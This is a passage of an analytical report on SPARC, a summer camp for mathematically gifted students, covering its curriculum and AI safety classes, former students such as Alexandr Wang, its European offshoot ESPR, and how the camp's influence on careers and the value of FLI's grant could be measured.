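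Students now take most classes in groups of six to eight, so a camp of 30 needs four or five teachers at a time. On a typical day they have three seminars in the morning, electives after lunch, activities and free time later on, and a guest speaker in the evening. Two days have no classes, which leaves at most nine days of teaching, or about 27 hours of seminars if each lasts an hour. With electives, students can easily match the 30 hours of 2016, even though the camp is shorter.

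Much of the older curriculum remains. Students still study cognitive biases, practice improvisation and learn to make calibrated forecasts. A class called "Statistical street fighting" teaches them to use basic arithmetic to spot dubious claims, and a negotiation workshop teaches them to look for agreements that benefit everyone. Technical classes cover topology, statistics and type theory, a branch of logic used in programming languages.

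SPARC now has separate classes on AI safety, and the organizers describe their AI teaching as "more safety oriented". The teachers have worked at MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. The wider staff includes employees of MATS and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. None of these three organizations existed in 2016, when SPARC's AI teaching depended largely on its founders and their friends. Zhang, now a mathematics professor at San Jose State University, still directs the camp and is the only founder the organizers named in their 2026 appeal for funds.

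Finance is prominent too. A former Jane Street trader teaches a class on markets, some staff work at Hudson River Trading, and guest speakers have come from Citadel, Anthropic and the payments company Stripe. Students who hear about AI safety therefore also meet people from a very different and well-paid field, at firms that hire people with strong mathematical skills.

The organizers emphasize AI much more to funders than to students. Their Manifund appeal lists AI literacy among the main topics. SPARC's 2026 home page describes subjects "from causal modeling to cognitive science" and doesn't mention AI, and its 2024 page uses the same wording. None of the four sample classes on the student-life page is about AI. Earlier, the proposal to FLI had also emphasized AI more than Zhang's interview did.

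The organizers also encourage students to pursue their own projects at camp, hoping this will give them the confidence to take on larger ones later. At past camps, students have built what the organizers call the largest origami dragon in the world and a zip line to carry food between buildings.

Many students now arrive with an interest in AI. The organizers say the fields that attract them include mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally), consciousness, and policy. In 2016 an instructor might have been the first person to discuss AI safety with a student, but in 2026 an instructor is more likely to be helping a student pursue an interest that began elsewhere.

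## What SPARC's students went on to do

SPARC's organizers praise their former students but rarely name them. On SPARC's 2024 home page, *Quantitative rigor meets personal growth*, they wrote that alumni had become "world-class researchers and leaders of high valuation companies". They made a similar claim, again without names, in their 2026 funding appeal, Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 SPARC*. They also wrote in the appeal that SPARC has helped students run mathematics competitions at their colleges and organize retreats for programmers and writers. None of this shows how many alumni went into AI safety, or whether the camp influenced that choice.

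### Who counts as a former student

The safest approach is to count only people who have said publicly that they attended, or whose attendance is stated in a reliable profile. Contest results are not enough, because most Olympiad students never went to SPARC. Being friends with someone who attended is not enough either. Instructors also don't count. Christiano, Steinhardt and Critch founded the camp and Schulman taught there, so their careers in AI are not results of attending it.

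Three people meet this standard by name.

| Former student | Attended | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Chen | 2013 and 2014 | Junior counselor at SPARC in 2015 |
| Ofer Grossman | Probably before 2015 | Doctorate in theoretical computer science, SPARC instructor, founder of a tutoring company |
| Alexandr Wang | 2014 or 2015 | Founder of Scale AI, then head of an AI lab at Meta |

None of the three is known as an alignment researcher, so there are no documented former students in the field. There are probably some, since Shlegeris knew SPARC and ESPR alumni working on effective altruists' priorities, and few researchers would mention a two-week camp from high school in a professional biography. A more thorough search might well find them.

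### Which students the grant could have reached

FLI's 2015 grant came after the 2012, 2013 and 2014 camps, so the later achievements of students who attended only in those years are not results of the grant. Other funders paid for the camps held after FLI's last installment. FLI may have helped students at those later camps indirectly, for instance if its grant led to AI classes that the organizers kept, but many other things also shaped those camps.

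That leaves the students from 2016, 2017, and either 2015 or 2018. At 30 to 35 students per camp, the three camps had 90 to 105 places in total. The number of individual students is probably a little lower, since some, like Chen, attended twice.

No named student clearly belongs to this group, though Wang is a borderline case. Chen was a student too early, and Grossman almost certainly was as well. The Hertz Foundation's *Ofer Grossman* lists him as a 2017 fellow who had already been an undergraduate at MIT, and Hertz fellowships pay for doctoral study.

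Time partly explains the gap. Someone who attended at 17 in 2016 is now about 27, old enough to have finished a doctorate but too young to have done much research since. Any results of the grant may only now be starting to show.

### Alexandr Wang

Wang is the best-known former student. In June 2024 he told Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, how the camp had affected his career. According to *An Interview with Scale AI CEO Alex Wang About the Data Pillar* (Thompson, 2024), Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where both his parents were physicists at the national laboratory. They began teaching him mechanics before he started elementary school. He reached the last stage of selection for the national Olympiad teams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but made none of them. He left high school a year early, and at 17 he moved to Silicon Valley to work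 as an engineer at Quora.

About a year later, just before starting at MIT, Wang went to a summer camp run by a group of "mostly effective altruists". Thompson's transcript has "Spark", but Wang named Christiano as one of the organizers, so he clearly meant SPARC. Researchers had only recently got neural networks to recognize images well. Wang recalled that the people running the camp "were all about deep learning", the method behind those networks. People he considered smarter and more experienced than he was told him that deep learning was clearly one of the most important things to work on.

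They were also starting to debate AI safety. Wang remembered the argument that continued progress in deep learning would lead to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work), and that safety would then be one of the biggest problems.

Wang knew little about deep learning, so he spent a year at MIT studying it and trained neural networks in his dorm room. One identified emotions from photographs of faces. To build it, he took tutorial code for a different image-recognition task and replaced the dataset. He said that after the program had run for twelve hours, the network "smashed" every other method.

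Wang concluded that the network's performance depended mostly on its data. To improve it further, he had to look through the images, correct their labels and find new ones, which he found "incredibly painful". Very smart people were working on chips and algorithms, but few were working on data. In 2016 he started Scale AI, which organizes large numbers of people to label and write data for training AI. By 2024 investors valued it at $13.8 billion, and roughly 100,000 people were doing its more expert work. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, according to Contrary Research, and Wang left to lead Meta's superintelligence lab.

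Wang dated the camp to "basically 2014 era", but other details suggest August 2015. He said he went right before college, studied deep learning for a year and started the company in 2016. He also used TensorFlow, which Google released in November 2015. Either way, FLI deserves little credit for his attendance, since even in 2015 its grant probably came too late to affect admissions.

If Wang's memory is right, the organizers were talking to students about deep learning and AI safety before they added AI classes in 2016. Students who attended during the years of the FLI grant might therefore have heard much of the same without FLI's money.

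It is unclear how much the camp changed Wang's path. In CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership*, an interview at a Washington think tank, he gave a shorter version of his story, in which he went from Los Alamos to MIT and became convinced of AI's importance around the time of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The two versions are compatible, since people shorten their life stories to suit the audience. But even without the camp, a technically gifted student who reached MIT in 2015 would probably have encountered deep learning within a year or two.

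Wang told Thompson that choosing the right problem matters ten times as much as solving it well. SPARC's instructors emphasized a similar idea about careers, but Wang credited Quora, where he saw the results of the company's experiments and noticed that changing the color of a button could matter as much as making the site 20% faster.

The camp may mainly have made Wang start sooner. A year's head start is usually a modest gain for a researcher, but it can be worth much more to a company founder. Wang's timing was good because in 2016 investors were putting billions of dollars into self-driving cars, which needed huge numbers of labeled images. Two years later, he might have faced an established competitor.

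The organizers told Wang that deep learning was important and that its safety would become a major problem. By his own account, he built his career on the first of these ideas. Critics of such camps worry about this outcome. It is much easier to get an ambitious 18-year-old excited about a technology than about its dangers, and in 2015 there were far more jobs and investors for people who wanted to build AI than for people who wanted to make it safe.

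The camp did not necessarily do harm through Wang. If he had not started Scale AI, another company might have met the same demand. Some of Scale AI's data also helps make models safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Wang credits Christiano with inventing, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers rely on it to make models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

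Wang's interview with Thompson shows that Wang had heard the case for safety and remembered it ten years later, but not that it changed how he ran Scale AI. He may therefore not be the safety-conscious developer that SPARC hoped for in its proposal. An evaluator who only counted alumni with influence in AI would call him SPARC's greatest success, while one who thinks AI is advancing too fast might consider his career harmful.

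### What FLI reported in 2018

In May 2018, FLI described SPARC's results in Davey's article, part of a series on its AI safety grants. By then, "a few AI-oriented alumni" had founded AlphaSheets, which made a programmable spreadsheet for finance, designed to reduce errors. Others were leading a "hacker house" (a shared home for programmers) with people in Silicon Valley. Grossman had returned to SPARC as a staff member.

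Most of this probably began with students who attended before the grant. Employbl's company directory entry, *AlphaSheets*, dates the company's founding to 2015 and describes its team as being from MIT. Founders who were already at college in 2015 would have gone to SPARC in 2014 or earlier. The entry lists four founders but doesn't show which of them attended. The company had raised about $5.5 million, so the alumni had done well, but its product, an improved spreadsheet, has little to do with AI safety. Davey gives no names or dates for the hacker house.

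Grossman's work is better documented and has even less to do with alignment. As an undergraduate he worked on derandomization, the study of when a computer can do without random choices, and his company matches Olympiad students with tutors. His clearest contribution to SPARC's goals is his teaching there. Camps often keep going this way, with former students replacing founders who have moved on, but his teaching matters for AI safety only if his students go into the field.

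Zhang told Davey that former students were forming many social groups around different interests, "like a bunch of little sparks", and that nobody quite knew what they would become. He was excited about the next five years. That period ended in 2023, and SPARC's later descriptions of its alumni are no more specific than his.

### The European program

SPARC's most visible offshoot is EuroSPARC, which CFAR piloted in 2016 as an eight-day camp for mathematically gifted high-school students. Open Philanthropy paid for the pilot with $120,000 of its grant to CFAR that year, according to its *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*. The organizers renamed the camp the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) and held it in the United Kingdom in 2017 and 2018.

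Open Philanthropy's support for ESPR grew quickly. It first awarded $340,000 over two years for a two-week camp of about 40 students aged 16 to 19. Good Ventures' *CFAR* (2017) dates this grant to May 2017. After ESPR became independent of CFAR, Open Philanthropy gave another $510,000 over two years. A further grant of $4,715,000 also paid for a residency program for alumni in London. Its four grants total $5,685,000, more than three times what it gave SPARC.

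ESPR moved its operations to the Czech Republic in 2019. FABRIC, a Prague nonprofit, now runs it and other camps in Europe and Asia with funding from Carina Initiatives. Jan Kulveit, ESPR's director, also leads an alignment research group. Zhang is a senior advisor, and ESPR's instructors have included Tomáš Gavenčiak of Charles University, who is interested in how AI could learn people's values. Students curious about alignment can therefore meet people who work on it, as they could at SPARC.

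Davey's description of ESPR as a camp about AI risk seems too strong. When Open Philanthropy made the 2017 grant, it described a varied curriculum, mostly connected to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The staff also disagreed about the camp's purpose. In *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem*, a 2016 student who later joined the staff recalled wanting the camp to produce people who would work on rationality and effective altruism. Colleagues objected, and the writer later changed their mind.

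ESPR is a result of SPARC, the American camp its founders copied, but it is hard to attribute to FLI's grant. CFAR already had a model to copy and another funder for the pilot, so EuroSPARC would very likely have gone ahead without FLI.

### Whether they would have succeeded anyway

A list of successful alumni can't show what SPARC achieved, because the organizers chose students who were likely to succeed. If 30 campers had the same prospects as the top Olympiad scorers that Agarwal and colleagues followed, about 17 would earn doctorates even if the camp taught them nothing. Wang, for example, had worked as an engineer in Silicon Valley and nearly made three national teams before he arrived at SPARC.

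Students also select themselves by interest. In *SPARC applications are now live*, a former student urged readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, to apply. The student had found the camp "incredible", above all for meeting people their own age who talked about the same ideas, but was already a frequent reader of the forum, where AI risk is a common topic. Similarly, the ESPR student who later joined the staff said the camp had drawn them "deeper" into ideas they evidently already knew. If either went on to work in alignment, the camp would deserve only part of the credit.

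One way to estimate that part is to ask participants to guess what they would have done otherwise. CFAR (2017) did this in *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* with people who had attended its own workshops, most of them adults. Patrick LaVictoire, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that CFAR had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%. If he was right, and if CFAR deterred nobody like him who would otherwise have joined, there was an even chance that he would not have joined without CFAR, which could then count him as half an additional researcher. Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, put the chance that she would never have joined without CFAR at between 10% and 50%. Scott Garrabrant thought that without CFAR he would most likely have arrived half a year later.

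These estimates are more informative than a list of names, but they are guesses. LaVictoire warned that he did not expect his estimates to be especially well calibrated. CFAR also picked alumni who were already doing relevant work, so the exercise left out anyone its workshops had not influenced or had discouraged.

CFAR counted FLI among its successes. Four of FLI's five founders had attended CFAR's workshops, and Tegmark called CFAR "instrumental in the birth" of the institute. That experience may have made FLI's leaders more willing to believe that a short program could change a career, although outside experts reviewed the proposals.

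A lottery would give a much better answer. The organizers could pick more suitable applicants than they have room for, choose who attends at random, and follow both groups for years. Any large difference between the groups would then probably come from the camp.

SPARC's small size makes its effect on students' careers hard to measure. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of the students who lost the lottery went into alignment research, and that attending the camp doubled the rate to 10%. Researchers would need about 430 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. At 30 students a year, SPARC would need more than 14 summers to admit that many.

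They could get an answer sooner by measuring something more common, such as whether students take a course or an internship in AI safety within three years. If the camp raised that share from 20% to 40%, about 80 students in each group, or just under three summers' worth, would be enough to detect the difference. An internship is a weaker result than a research career, but it would at least show whether students' interests had changed.

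The organizers can no longer hold a lottery for the camps that FLI helped fund, but if they kept their records, they could compare the students of 2016 and 2017 with applicants they narrowly turned down. This would be less reliable than a lottery because the organizers presumably saw something better in the students they chose, and with so few students, the comparison could detect only a very large effect. Comparing the 2016 and 2017 students with earlier ones would be worse, since interest in AI was rising everywhere in those years.

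When Open Philanthropy renewed CFAR's general funding, it said it would judge the grant mainly on whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programs improved people's careers. Of the five follow-up questions it published for its 2016 grant to SPARC, four were about the new logistics manager, one was about raising money from companies, and none was about what students went on to do.
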